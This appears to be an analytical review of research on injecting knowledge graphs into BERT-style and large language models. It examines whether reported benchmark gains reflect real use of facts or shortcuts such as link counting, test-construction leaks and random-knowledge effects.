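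Rozen, Amar and colleagues (2021), in *Teach the Rules, Provide the Facts*, propose that a model learn general rules and get facts from a database. A model can learn from "Alice ate a banana" and "Alice ate a fruit" the general rule that a thing usually implies its category. It then needs only the triple (pangolin, is a, animal) to apply the rule to a pangolin. Developers can handle new words by adding triples instead of retraining the model.

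A model pretrained on enough text will already have encountered many such facts, but pretraining may leave gaps. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) reports that, on GLUE's diagnostic set, BERT did better than its predecessor ELMo on word meaning but not on world knowledge. Faldu, Sheth and colleagues add in *KI-BERT* (2021) that specialised fields have little labelled data and many terms, such as "greenhouse effect", that BERT has to piece together from their parts.

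If the argument is right, injection should help most when training data are scarce and when the answer depends on a fact in the graph.

### Five ways to inject knowledge

The simplest way is to write the facts into the input as words. The model in *ExBERT* (2021) retrieves triples from ConceptNet, ranks them and passes the best ones to BERT as short sentences. The danger is that the extra words distract the model from the original text. An earlier system, K-BERT, limits this by restricting attention, the mechanism by which BERT lets each word take in information from the others. The weight that word *i* gives to word *j* is

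*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ + *M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ + *M*ᵢₖ)

where *s*ᵢⱼ is a score that the model computes from the two words. Normally *M* is zero everywhere. K-BERT sets it to minus infinity for pairs that should not interact, which makes their weight zero. In a version by Xu, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Help General NLU?*, a definition of "sponge" at the end of the input can reach the sentence only through the word "sponge".

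A second method converts the facts into vectors, which are lists of numbers like those that the model uses for words. A common technique, TransE, chooses the vectors so that subject plus relation comes close to object: wheat + is a ≈ cereal. Corn has the same relation to cereal, so its vector ends up near that of wheat. Xu and colleagues pass such a vector *h* through a small network and add the result to the word's own vector:

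new vector = word vector + α · MLP(*h*)

BERT was not pretrained with these vectors, so α starts at zero and rises slowly during fine-tuning, to 0.3 at most. Storing a vector for every entity can take a lot of memory. KnowBert uses 406 million parameters to store vectors for about 470,000 entities, compared with 110 million for BERT itself.

Developers can also change the attention scores directly. KIM (Knowledge-based Inference Model), built by Chen and colleagues, adds a constant λ to the score of any two words that WordNet links. If "wheat" has equal scores with all seven words of "A person standing in a corn field", each word gets a weight of 14 percent. With λ = 0.2, the weight of "corn" rises to 17 percent, and with λ = 20 it rises to almost 100 percent. Chen and colleagues chose λ by its results on development data. The best value was 0.2 with the full training set and 20 with only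 0.8 percent of it, so the model did best with a much larger λ when it had few examples.

Adapters are small networks that developers attach to a pretrained model. K-Adapter trains a separate adapter for each kind of knowledge and leaves the original weights unchanged, because further training could overwrite what the model has already learned. With RoBERTa-large, this adds 29 million parameters to the model's 355 million. Its developers tested it on tasks such as question answering and reported no GLUE results.

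The last method runs a graph network alongside the text encoder. The system selects the part of the graph around the entities in the text and gives each node a vector. In each round, every node updates its vector using those of its neighbours. After two rounds, information from "corn" has reached "wheat" through "cereal", so the network can combine facts from different triples. The system then merges the result with the text. In *Position*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite GreaseLM as an example and note that such systems are used mainly for question answering.

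### KI-BERT and KAM-BERT on GLUE

KI-BERT searches the input for phrases that occur in ConceptNet but not in BERT's vocabulary. For ambiguous words such as "drain", a separate model picks the WordNet sense that fits the context. A two-layer network converts the entity vectors from these graphs into BERT's format, and KI-BERT appends them to the input as extra items. Each item gets the same position number as the words it stands for and exchanges information only with those words and with other entities of the same type in the same sentence. In one example, BERT wrongly labels two Quora questions as duplicates, although one is about Facebook during World War I and the other is about World War II. With ConceptNet's vectors for the two wars, KI-BERT classifies the pair correctly.

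Faldu and colleagues report a GLUE average of 80.46 for KI-BERT with ConceptNet, against 78.9 for their own run of BERT. Compared with the published score of 79.6 for BERT of the same size, the gain would shrink from 1.56 points to 0.86. ERNIE, an earlier model that uses Wikidata entities, averages slightly less than the published BERT. About three-fifths of KI-BERT's 1.56-point gain comes from two small tasks, CoLA and RTE. Facts about the world could plausibly help with RTE, but CoLA tests only grammar.

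The way the vectors enter the model also matters. When Faldu and colleagues let every word attend to every entity, the average fell to 79.51, only 0.6 above their BERT, even though the facts were the same.

The results on SciTail, an inference dataset made from science questions, fit the argument better. KI-BERT's lead over BERT grew from about two points with all the training data (92.89 percent against 90.97) to about five with 15 percent of it (90.82 against 85.74). With the smaller amount of data, KI-BERT also slightly beat a version of BERT three times its size.

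One of Faldu and colleagues' examples complicates the explanation. BERT wrongly judged, with 99.99 percent confidence, that two questions about the greenhouse effect were not duplicates. KI-BERT judged the pair correctly with 57 percent confidence even without any entity vectors, and adding all the vectors raised its confidence only to 62 percent. The researchers suggest that KI-BERT had absorbed the knowledge during training. It may also have learned something unrelated to the facts, which random-knowledge controls can help to detect.

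KAM-BERT changes the attention scores. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Attention with Knowledge-Assisted Attention Maps*, motivate it with an advertising example: BERT failed to connect a search for "glipizide", a diabetes drug, with an advertisement for a pharmacy. KAM-BERT builds three extra matrices. One marks words that belong to the same name, and another marks words that belong to the same phrase. The third records how often two words occur together, measured by their pointwise mutual information:

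PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

This is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. KAM-BERT also adds a few strongly associated words that the sentence lacks, such as "antidiabetic". It merges the matrices with BERT's own scores to get *A*ₛₑₘ, and then mixes the two:

*A* = softmax( α*A*ₛₑₘ + (1 – α)*A*ₛₐ )

where *A*ₛₐ is BERT's original score matrix. The best α was 0.2.

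Bai and colleagues report that the GLUE average rose from 77.5 to 78.7 for BERT-base, from 80.5 to 81.4 for BERT-large, and from 83.9 to 84.6 for RoBERTa-large. The BERT-base gain looks too high. Averaging their task scores the way the GLUE website does reproduces both figures for BERT-large, but gives about 77.8 and 78.6 for BERT-base, a gain of 0.8 instead of 1.2. Half of the 0.8-point gain comes from CoLA, which rose from 50.1 to 53.7, while RTE stayed at 67.9. CoLA was still 51.2 with α at zero, which removes the extra matrices from the mix, so part of the CoLA gain has some other source.

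KAM-BERT is also weak evidence about knowledge graphs, because it didn't use one. Its added information came from a name recogniser, a grammar parser and search engine logs, and Bai and colleagues mention graphs only as a possible extension. Information about phrase boundaries could well help a model judge grammar, but it isn't the common knowledge that the argument is about.

### Four methods on eight models

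Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing four injection methods on the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA. They used ten tasks, which were all of GLUE except WNLI, plus labeling each word's part of speech and labeling the words that belong to names. Each score is the median of five seeds on the development set. They report an average gain of about 0.46 points and conclude that added knowledge clearly helps on some tasks and does no harm on the others.

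The detailed results are less favourable. The 0.46 figure appears to include only the best method for each model. The table shows the change in GLUE average for each method across all eight models.

| What the model receives | Average change (points) | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definitions, as plain text | –0.78 | 1 of 8 |
| The same definitions, with restricted attention | +0.25 | 7 of 8 |
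| Vectors made from the definitions | +0.17 | 7 of 8 |
| Vectors from the Wikidata graph | –0.40 | 1 of 8 |

The only method that used a knowledge graph lowered the average score of seven of the eight models. Half of the average change of –0.40 comes from ELECTRA-large's fall from 72.13 to 59.35 on CoLA, but most of the other changes were also negative. ELECTRA-large had the highest score without knowledge injection and scored lower with all four methods, which contradicts the conclusion that added knowledge does no harm.

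RoBERTa gained most on CoLA, SST-2 and RTE. With definitions and restricted attention, RoBERTa-large gained 1.8 points on CoLA and 1.1 on RTE, but hardly changed on MNLI. RTE has 277 development items, so its gain amounts to three more correct answers. All eight models improved on part-of-speech tagging, name recognition and SST-2 with at least one of the methods. Dictionary definitions therefore seem to help a little with words and grammar, but they made almost no difference on MNLI and QQP, where a small gain would be easiest to establish.

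### Items that need a specific fact

GLUE may be a poor test of the benefits of added knowledge. Rozen and colleagues found that less than 0.05 percent of the items in MNLI depend on where a place is. A model could become much better at using such facts without any visible change in its score.

Glockner and colleagues built a test, often called Breaking NLI, in which every item requires knowledge of what words mean. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word in each, for example changing a man holding a saxophone to a man holding an electric guitar. Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data. Crowdworkers checked the resulting 8,193 pairs. People score about 94 percent on them, but the ESIM model's accuracy fell from 87.9 percent on SNLI to 65.6 percent on the new test.

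KIM is ESIM with WordNet added. For each pair of words, it receives five numbers that record whether the words are synonyms, opposites, or members of the same category, whether the first is a category that includes the second, and whether the second is a category that includes the first. Adding WordNet raised scores only slightly on ordinary tests. KIM scored 88.6 percent on SNLI, compared with 88.0 for ESIM, and 77.2 on MNLI's matched items, compared with 76.8. On Breaking NLI, KIM scored 83.5 percent, 18 points higher than ESIM.

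| Example of a replacement | Items | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico → Peru | 613 | 25.4 | 70.8 |
| fifth → 16th | 663 | 21.0 | 56.6 |
| lemonade → beer | 731 | 63.7 | 96.6 |
| Mars → Venus | 60 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| happy → joyful | 894 | 99.7 | 92.1 |
| All items | 8,193 | 65.6 | 83.5 |

The total is misleading in one respect, because 7,164 of the items are contradictions and a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4 percent and beat KIM. But that program would get every entailment wrong, including items such as "happy" and "joyful". Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, ran the models again and reported each label separately. KIM recognised 79 percent of the contradictions and 97 percent of the entailments, while ESIM recognised 47 and 99 percent. With the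 two labels weighted equally, KIM scores 88 percent, ESIM 73 and the one-answer program 50, so WordNet did help KIM to tell contradictions from entailments.

The planet items show that a model can be given a fact and not use it. A simple program that only looks up the two words in WordNet got all 60 items right, while KIM got three.

KIM's results also support the claim about scarce data. When trained on about 4,000 examples from SNLI, KIM scored 72.6 percent and ESIM scored 62.4 percent. Chen and colleagues then gave KIM random subsets of WordNet's relations, and accuracy rose with the size of the subset. This is some evidence that the content of the added knowledge matters, because the model itself stayed the same.

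Pretraining soon reduced the need for WordNet. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) tested BERT on Breaking NLI without added facts. BERT-base scored 92.2 percent and BERT-large 94.2 percent. For most of these words, pretraining on a large amount of text helped more than WordNet had.

Li and colleagues, some of whom had worked on KIM, argue that the two sources still complement each other. On a test of opposites, BERT got 56.1 percent right and KIM 49.1, and at least one of them was right on 65.2 percent. KIM tended to do better than BERT where WordNet contained the relevant pair, such as "inside" and "outside". However, any second model will get some items right that the first gets wrong. ESIM, which does not use WordNet, scored only 32.0 percent on this test, but at least one of BERT and ESIM was right on 61.6 percent. Only the 3.6-point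 difference between the two pairs could reflect what WordNet adds, and a real system would also need a way to choose between its two models' answers.

InferBERT, developed by Rozen and colleagues, is a fairer test of injecting knowledge after BERT. It learns two vectors for each relation, one for each end, and none for individual entities. For example, if Wikidata lists Germany as the country of origin of the company Emporis, and the premise mentions Emporis while the hypothesis mentions Germany, InferBERT adds one of the two country-of-origin vectors to each word. It would use the same two vectors for any other company and its country, so it can learn what the relation implies without memorising examples.

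Rozen and colleagues wrote items for four relations and trained on 660 to 960 examples of each. None of the linked entities in the test items appeared in training. The table shows accuracy on the test items and, in the last column, on MNLI.

| Model | Category | Location | Colour | Country of origin | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no added facts | 65.7 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 69.1 | 83.4 |
| KnowBert, entity vectors | 66.7 | 69.1 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
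| K-BERT, facts as text | 68.3 | 67.6 | 56.6 | 71.4 | 83.2 |
| InferBERT, relation vectors | 82.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 | 88.9 | 82.3 |

InferBERT leads BERT by 13 to 20 points. Each test set has 230 to 318 items, so the standard error of each score is two to three points, and the lead is too large to be due to chance. K-BERT had the same facts and gained almost nothing, which suggests that models of this size learn much more easily from a marked relation than from a written-out triple. KnowBert's results are harder to compare because it lacked some of the facts about colours and companies.

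The design of the items makes one shortcut possible. For each premise, crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses that mentioned the right country, one for each label. The researchers then swapped in a wrong country to make three more. In the published example, a German company posts forms on its website, and all three hypotheses about a French company are neutral. If most items follow this pattern, a model can answer "neutral" whenever the graph shows no link. That is a sensible use of the fact here, but it would fail wherever the graph has gaps. The model would still have to read the other half of the items to judge them.

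These results best support the view that injecting knowledge improves understanding, but they came with a slightly lower score on MNLI, one of GLUE's tasks. A higher GLUE average is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a model has learned to use facts.

### Graphs for large language models

The argument now mostly concerns large language models, which are trained on far more text than BERT was. Their knowledge stops at the end of their training data, and they sometimes state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In their 2026 position paper, Wang and colleagues argue that graphs, which people can update and check, can help with both problems. The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends graphs especially for specialised fields.

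Most current systems retrieve facts when a question arrives and put them in the model's prompt, a method that descends from writing triples into the input. Ordinary retrieval looks for passages that resemble the question. According to *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026), this can miss how facts relate and bring in redundant text. In GraphRAG, a language model first turns a collection of documents into a graph, then groups related entities and summarises each group. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) argues that models need such explicit relations to reason reliably over several steps.

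*RAGU* (2026) proposes that this might suit small models in particular, because world knowledge grows almost in proportion to a model's number of parameters, while language skills grow much more slowly. A small model could then read nearly as well as a large one and take its facts from a knowledge graph. In support, the paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained for language skills built better knowledge graphs than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

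Building the graph is slow. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 took 281 minutes to index a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words. Many systems therefore work from a fixed snapshot, which weakens the claim that graphs keep a model up to date, although newer methods can add documents without rebuilding the whole graph. Retrieval can also fail. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) points out that a search guided only by the question may miss the evidence or bury it among irrelevant facts, and proposes training the retriever on known answers.

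This work supports a narrower claim than the one about GLUE. If someone asks who runs a company today, the missing fact is the answer, so a model that receives it will do better. But an inference item only requires a model to judge what follows from its premise. Large models already got nearly all of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free items right without a graph, so added facts can improve their results on such items only slightly.

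## The view that added knowledge gives models more to exploit

When a system adds facts to a text, the model also receives incidental information, such as how many facts the system found. Some researchers who build such systems warn that a model may use this information to raise its score while ignoring what the facts mean. The direct evidence that a model can score well by counting facts is good, but it comes from tests outside GLUE and doesn't establish how often this happens on GLUE.

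### The warning and its sources

Kaushik Roy, Yuxin Zi and Amit Sheth of the University of South Carolina gave this warning in two 2023 papers, each with other co-authors. They do not oppose knowledge injection, and Sheth also helped to develop KI-BERT. In *Knowledge-Infused Self Attention Transformers*, Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023) object that developers insert knowledge wherever it raises the score. BERT and its successors have many interacting parts, and the researchers fear that these parts will overfit through the extra parameters or fit spurious patterns specific to one task. They conclude that performance scores alone do not make clear how much the added knowledge improves understanding.

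Zi, Veeramani and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in the abstract of *RDR*, where they treat it as established that models exploit "statistical artifacts within the encoded external knowledge" to inflate their scores. But the works they cite are McCoy and colleagues' study of HANS and Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, neither of which examined a model with injected knowledge. In the body of the paper, Zi and colleagues cite them only for the general claim that models can manipulate benchmarks. Roy and colleagues rely on the same two works. HANS makes the warning plausible, since a model that relies on word overlap might also rely on a pattern in a graph, but it is not evidence that models do so.

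Roy and colleagues' own results show that such gains are hard to interpret. They added information from ConceptNet and WordNet to XLNet, another successor to BERT. Without it, XLNet's accuracy on MNLI was 72.3 percent. Accuracy rose to 75.3 percent when they changed only the word vectors in the first layer, to 82.1 when they also changed that layer's attention scores, and to 88.5 when they did both in every layer. They take these gains, together with two new metrics, as evidence that knowledge helps. But their starting score was almost 12 points below the 84 percent that McCoy and colleagues got from the older BERT, so much of the 16-point gain may come from a poorly trained baseline.

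Injection could inflate a score in at least three ways:

- Some feature of the retrieved facts, such as their number, may correlate with the label.
- The creators of the test may have built it from the same graph that the model receives.
- The added module may help because it has more parameters, whatever facts it carries.

Each possibility calls for a different check: items from another source, another graph, or the same module with meaningless input.

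### A rule that only counts links

Suppose a system looks up the links in ConceptNet between the words of a premise and the words of a hypothesis. In an invented dataset, half of the pairs are entailments. These have 20 links on average, and the other pairs have 10. In both groups the numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 5. A program that answers "entailment" whenever it finds more than 15 links has an accuracy of

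Φ( (20 – 10) / 2σ ) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The program gets 84 percent right without reading the sentences or checking what any link means. If the numbers varied twice as much, with a σ of 10, it would still get 69 percent right.

A model that also reads the text can combine the two sources. If the link count is independent of the text once the label is known, finding *n* links multiplies the odds of entailment by

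*e*^(0.4(*n* – 15))

Suppose the model gives entailment a probability of 30 percent from the text alone. Twenty links multiply the odds by 7.4, which raises the probability to 76 percent, so the model changes its answer to entailment. On this dataset, the new answer will usually be right.

Such a correlation could easily arise because sentences that share words tend to mention the same or related concepts. The number of links may therefore just be another measure of word overlap. Longer sentences also contain more concepts to link. In a second dataset where both groups average 15 links, the program would be right only half the time. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Zi and colleagues report link counts for GLUE's sentence pairs, so we don't know how strong the correlation is there.

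### Graph Soft Counter

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, found that counting links is enough to match elaborate graph networks on two tests outside GLUE. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five possible answers, and OpenBookQA has elementary science questions with four. The systems they examined retrieve the part of ConceptNet around the concepts in the question and each option. A graph network processes that part, while RoBERTa-large reads the text.

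Wang and colleagues first used a pruning method to find the weights that a network can do without. In three leading graph networks, it removed nearly all the weights that process the concepts' initial vectors. Accuracy did not fall, even though these vectors are the networks' main source of information for telling concepts apart. In QA-GNN, the best of the three, the method kept many of the weights that process link types.

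They then built a much simpler module, Graph Soft Counter, which has no concept vectors. A small network assigns each link a value between 0 and 1, based only on the type of link and on whether the concepts at its ends come from the question, the option or elsewhere. The module adds up these values over two rounds, and the system adds the total to RoBERTa's score for the option. If every value were 1, the module would simply be counting. In *Great Truths are Always Simple*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a similar module called SAFE. It counts the types of path that lead from the question to the option in one or two steps and ignores which concepts lie on them.

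The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last row is for an even simpler method from Wang and colleagues, which counts how often each type of link occurs and passes the counts to a small network.

| Module added to RoBERTa-large | Parameters in the module | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| RGCN | 365,000 | 68.41 | 62.45 |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
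| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| SAFE | 4,700 | 74.03 | 69.20 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |
| Plain count of link types | not given | 74.13 | not tested |

Graph Soft Counter has about a thousandth as many parameters as QA-GNN and scored slightly higher on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. It is safer to say that it matched QA-GNN, because the standard error is about 1.2 points for each CommonsenseQA score, which comes from roughly 1,200 questions, and about 2 points for OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions.

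Wang and colleagues conclude that the elaborate networks may do little more than count. The pruning results support this conclusion, though equal scores can't prove it, since two systems may reach the same accuracy in different ways. At the least, a high score on these tests is not evidence that a graph network reasons from one fact to the next.

### A test built from the injected graph

CommonsenseQA has a further problem, because Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built it from ConceptNet, the graph that all these systems use. In *CommonsenseQA*, they started with a concept such as "river" and three others that share a relation to it in ConceptNet, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which all have the location relation. A crowdworker then wrote three questions that mention a river, each answered by a different one of those three concepts. For each question, the worker also picked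 a fourth option with the same relation from ConceptNet and made up a fifth.

This design makes it harder to find the answer by simple association, since four of the options have the same link to the question's main concept. The handwritten option need not have that link, however, so a model with access to ConceptNet may be able to rule it out without understanding the question. TAU NLP, which maintains the test, warns on its *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* that models using ConceptNet may in effect face only four options.

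A rough calculation suggests how much this could be worth. RoBERTa-large without a graph gets 31.31 percent of the questions wrong. If its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong options, it picks the handwritten one on 7.83 percent of questions. If it could rule out that option and otherwise chose in the same proportions as before, its accuracy would be

68.69 / (100 – 7.83) = 74.5 percent

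This matches Graph Soft Counter's score, but partly by luck, because the even spread is only an assumption and RoBERTa may pick the handwritten options more or less often than the others. Still, the whole gain on CommonsenseQA could come from the way the test was made. Researchers could check this by deleting the handwritten options and comparing the models again.

CommonsenseQA seems to have few shortcuts for models that see only the text. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on the answer options without the questions, and it scored 21.8 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, RoBERTa scored 73.5 percent when trained on the options alone and 79.5 percent with the full input. So on CommonsenseQA, injecting ConceptNet may have introduced a shortcut that was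 not in the text.

OpenBookQA's creators did not build it from ConceptNet, so a leak of this kind can't explain the gains there.

### Facts that name the answer

Added knowledge can also reveal the answer through its wording. *Text-To-KG Alignment* (Wold, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) tested this with BERT on COPA-SSE, a version of a SuperGLUE task. Each item describes a situation and gives two possible causes or effects, and the model picks the more plausible one. For example, a man is ashamed of a scar on his face, and the model must choose between "He hid the scar with makeup" and "He explained the scar to strangers". For each item, people had written small graphs to explain the right answer.

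Wold and colleagues turned graphs from different sources into text and added that text to the input. They did the same for ExplaGraphs, a task in which a model judges whether an argument supports or counters a belief. The scores are averages over ten seeds, excluding outliers.

| Graph added to the input | COPA-SSE | ExplaGraphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| ConceptNet paths, found by exact word matching | 51.2 | 66.5 |
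| ConceptNet paths, found by improved matching | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| Machine-generated path between matched words | 56.2 | 73.6 |
| Machine-generated path between words from the human graph | 85.9 | 70.6 |
| Human graph | 96.6 | 80.3 |

The two rows with machine-generated paths used the same generator and differed only in the words at the ends of the path, but accuracy on COPA-SSE was 30 points higher when those words came from the human graph. Wold and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote the graphs copied phrases from the right option. If so, BERT could choose whichever option shared words with the graph. For instance, a graph that mentioned makeup would point to the first answer about the scar. The human end words made almost no difference on ExplaGraphs, which has no competing options for a graph to repeat.

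Ordinary systems don't have graphs written by people who know the answer, so the 96.6 percent result is little guide to how well such systems work. The experiment does show how readily BERT exploits graphs that give away the answer. It also shows that irrelevant facts can hurt performance. With ConceptNet paths found by word matching, BERT did little better on COPA-SSE than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

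The full human graphs raised the ExplaGraphs score by more than 10 points. This may be a real benefit of relevant knowledge, but the graphs also explain the right label and may contain subtler clues to it.

### Do added facts displace the old shortcuts?

More knowledge might make a model less dependent on shortcuts in the text. Branco and colleagues compared RoBERTa with COMET(BART), a language model further trained on a large graph of common-sense facts. COMET(BART) stores this knowledge in its weights and looks nothing up when it answers.

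COMET(BART) relied on partial information about as much as RoBERTa did. On PIQA, it scored 72.4 percent without the question and 79.4 percent with it. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 34.4 percent when given only the answer options, while RoBERTa scored 24.5 percent and guessing would score about 25. COMET(BART)'s extra training may have helped it to recognise plausible answers, or to find a pattern that RoBERTa missed.

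Branco and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers by replacing words in the test items with close synonyms. COMET(BART) lost a larger share of its accuracy than RoBERTa on three of the four tests. On CommonsenseQA, for example, it lost 31 percent of its accuracy, while RoBERTa lost 27 percent. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the knowledge, because COMET(BART) is based on a different language model, BART, which did not go through the same stress tests. But they show that training on a knowledge graph doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts.

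### Extra parameters

Roy and colleagues' concern about overfitting needs some qualification. Overfitting should normally lower a test score, not raise it.

The results on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA fit this expectation. The two smallest modules did best, while RGCN, with 365,000 parameters, did slightly worse than no module at all. If parameters were the main source of the gains, the largest modules should have helped most. The large modules were especially unreliable when training data were scarce. When Jiang and colleagues trained the systems on a tenth of the CommonsenseQA examples, RoBERTa alone scored 42.8 percent, MHGRN 32.0, QA-GNN 37.8 and SAFE 56.5. Other large modules, however, improved on RoBERTa in this setting.

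Overfitting can inflate a reported score if developers use the same items to choose a model and to evaluate it. For example, QA-GNN originally scored 70.53 on OpenBookQA, but Wang and colleagues found that its developers had picked the version from each training run that did best on the test questions. When Wang and colleagues instead picked the versions that did best on the development set, the average fell to 67.80. This mistake alone added 2.7 points, about as much as many papers claim for a new method.

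The same risk exists on GLUE, where many papers report development scores. Developers of a system with injected knowledge have more choices, such as which graph to use, how many facts to retrieve and where to insert them. If they try many combinations and report the best development score, some of the gain will be due to selection. Extra capacity could also make a model better at the task regardless of the facts, which would be a real improvement but not evidence that the knowledge helped. The gains of KI-BERT and KAM-BERT on CoLA, a grammar test, may come partly from extra capacity.

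### When a count is good evidence

Counting links is not necessarily a shortcut. If a question asks what a driver needs to start a car, a link between "car" and "keys" is a reason to choose "keys". A right answer usually has something to do with the question, so the number and type of links between them carry information. Jiang and colleagues take this view of their own module, SAFE, and report that it gives high values to paths with specific relations such as "causes" and "capable of", and low values to the vague "related to".

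The gains on OpenBookQA support this reply. With a version of RoBERTa that also received relevant science text, Graph Soft Counter raised accuracy from 78.4 to 86.7 percent. This gain is too large to be explained by the choice of the 500 test questions, and the test has no known connection to ConceptNet. On three other tests, SAFE improved on RoBERTa by 0.6, 1.9 and 4.0 points, though the 0.6-point gain is well within the margin of error.

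However, a useful count may still fall short of understanding, because a system that only counts types of link can't tell a relevant fact from an irrelevant one of the same type. It would also go wrong on questions whose wrong options have as many links of the right types as the correct answer. The values inside Graph Soft Counter are also hard to interpret as reasons for an answer. The highest values belong to links between two concepts in the question, and these links are largely the same for every option, so they do little to distinguish the options.

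The reply also assumes that models use the information in the links. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Chan and colleagues altered every link in the graphs of trained models and found that accuracy hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

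## Do the gains disappear when the knowledge is random?

If a model scores higher because it uses what the added facts mean, random facts should not help it. They also should not help if the model relies on an accidental pattern in the facts, such as entailments tending to have more links, because random facts will usually lack that pattern. But if the gain comes from the added module itself, or from the way extra input disturbs training, random facts should work about as well as real ones.

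Researchers can therefore divide a gain into two parts by scoring a model with no added knowledge, with random knowledge and with real knowledge:

real – none = (real – random) + (random – none)

In most experiments on models of BERT's size, nearly all of the gain from added knowledge comes from something other than the content of that knowledge. Large language models that read facts in their prompts depend much more on the content.

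If a gain survives when the added facts are replaced with random ones, the model needed neither the meaning of the facts nor a pattern in them. That result counts against both those who support adding knowledge and those who warn that models exploit the added facts. If the gain disappears, either side could still be right. The test can also miss a pattern that the random facts preserve. For example, if every item gets as many random facts as it had real ones, a model that only counts facts will score just as well.

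### When the swap happens

Researchers can replace the real facts with random ones in both training and testing, or only in testing. An invented example shows why the results can differ. Suppose a model has to decide whether a name refers to a person or an organisation, and the injected fact gives the right type for 80 percent of the training items. The model learns to multiply the odds of that type by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The table shows the results for a test item whose text alone gives the right answer a probability of 70 percent.

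| Facts in training | Fact at test time | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Right type | 90% |
| Real | Wrong type | 37% |
| Random | Either | 70% |

A model trained on random facts has learned to ignore them. A model trained on real facts can get an item wrong when the added fact is false, even if the text alone would have been enough to answer it. If accuracy falls when the facts are corrupted only at test time, this therefore shows that the trained model relies on them, but not that it does better than a model that never had them. To measure that improvement, researchers have to retrain the model.

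### Meaningless graphs on GLUE

The most direct evidence on GLUE comes from Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Revisiting of Linguistic Knowledge Fusion in Language Understanding Tasks*. They studied SIFT, a system that gives RoBERTa the output of a parser. A parser is a program that analyses sentences. For "The doctor paid the actor", it produces a graph with labelled links from "paid" to "doctor", the payer, and to "actor", the recipient.

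SIFT runs a graph network over RoBERTa's word vectors, with the words as nodes. It then takes the highest value of each component across all the words, which gives one vector for the whole graph, and adds it to what the classifier normally sees:

classifier input = [ *h*₀ ; max RGCN(*H*, *G*) ]

Here *H* holds the word vectors, *G* is the graph, RGCN is the graph network and *h*₀ is the vector of a marker at the start of the text. Without SIFT, the classifier gets only *h*₀.

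Yu and colleagues kept this design but swapped the parsed graphs for trivial ones in both training and testing. They replaced graphs of meaning with chains that linked each word to its neighbours and had random labels on the links. They also replaced trees of grammatical structure with balanced trees, whose shape does not depend on the grammar. The table gives the average GLUE development score, excluding WNLI, over several seeds.

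| Structure added | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Parsed graphs of meaning | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| The same, with only six relation types | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| Chains of neighbouring words | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| Parsed trees of grammar | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| Balanced trees | 87.1 | 89.5 |

The trivial structures scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the parsed ones in all four comparisons. There is no sign that the parser's analysis helped, though differences this small don't establish that the trivial structures are better. About two-thirds of RoBERTa-base's gain from parsed graphs of meaning came from CoLA and RTE, much like KI-BERT's gain from ConceptNet. The gain on MNLI was only 0.2 points.

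To find out what did help, Yu and colleagues changed the module on those two tasks.

| Input to the classifier | CoLA, base | CoLA, large | RTE, base | RTE, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's usual vector | 63.1 | 68.0 | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| With SIFT and parsed graphs | 64.8 | 69.7 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| With extra transformer layers instead | 64.8 | 70.1 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| With the maximum of the word vectors, no extra layers | 64.5 | 69.4 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

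Ordinary transformer layers, like those in RoBERTa, did as well as the graph network. Even when Yu and colleagues removed the graph network and passed on only the maximum of RoBERTa's own word vectors, 70 to 84 percent of SIFT's gain remained. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the classifier information from all the words instead of a single summary vector, which "extra capacity" doesn't quite describe. These percentages are rough because the standard deviation on RTE was as high as 1.6 points.

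Yu and colleagues also trained on 5 to 50 percent of the examples from CoLA and RTE. The chains still did about as well as the parsed graphs, so the parser's information was no more useful when examples were scarce.

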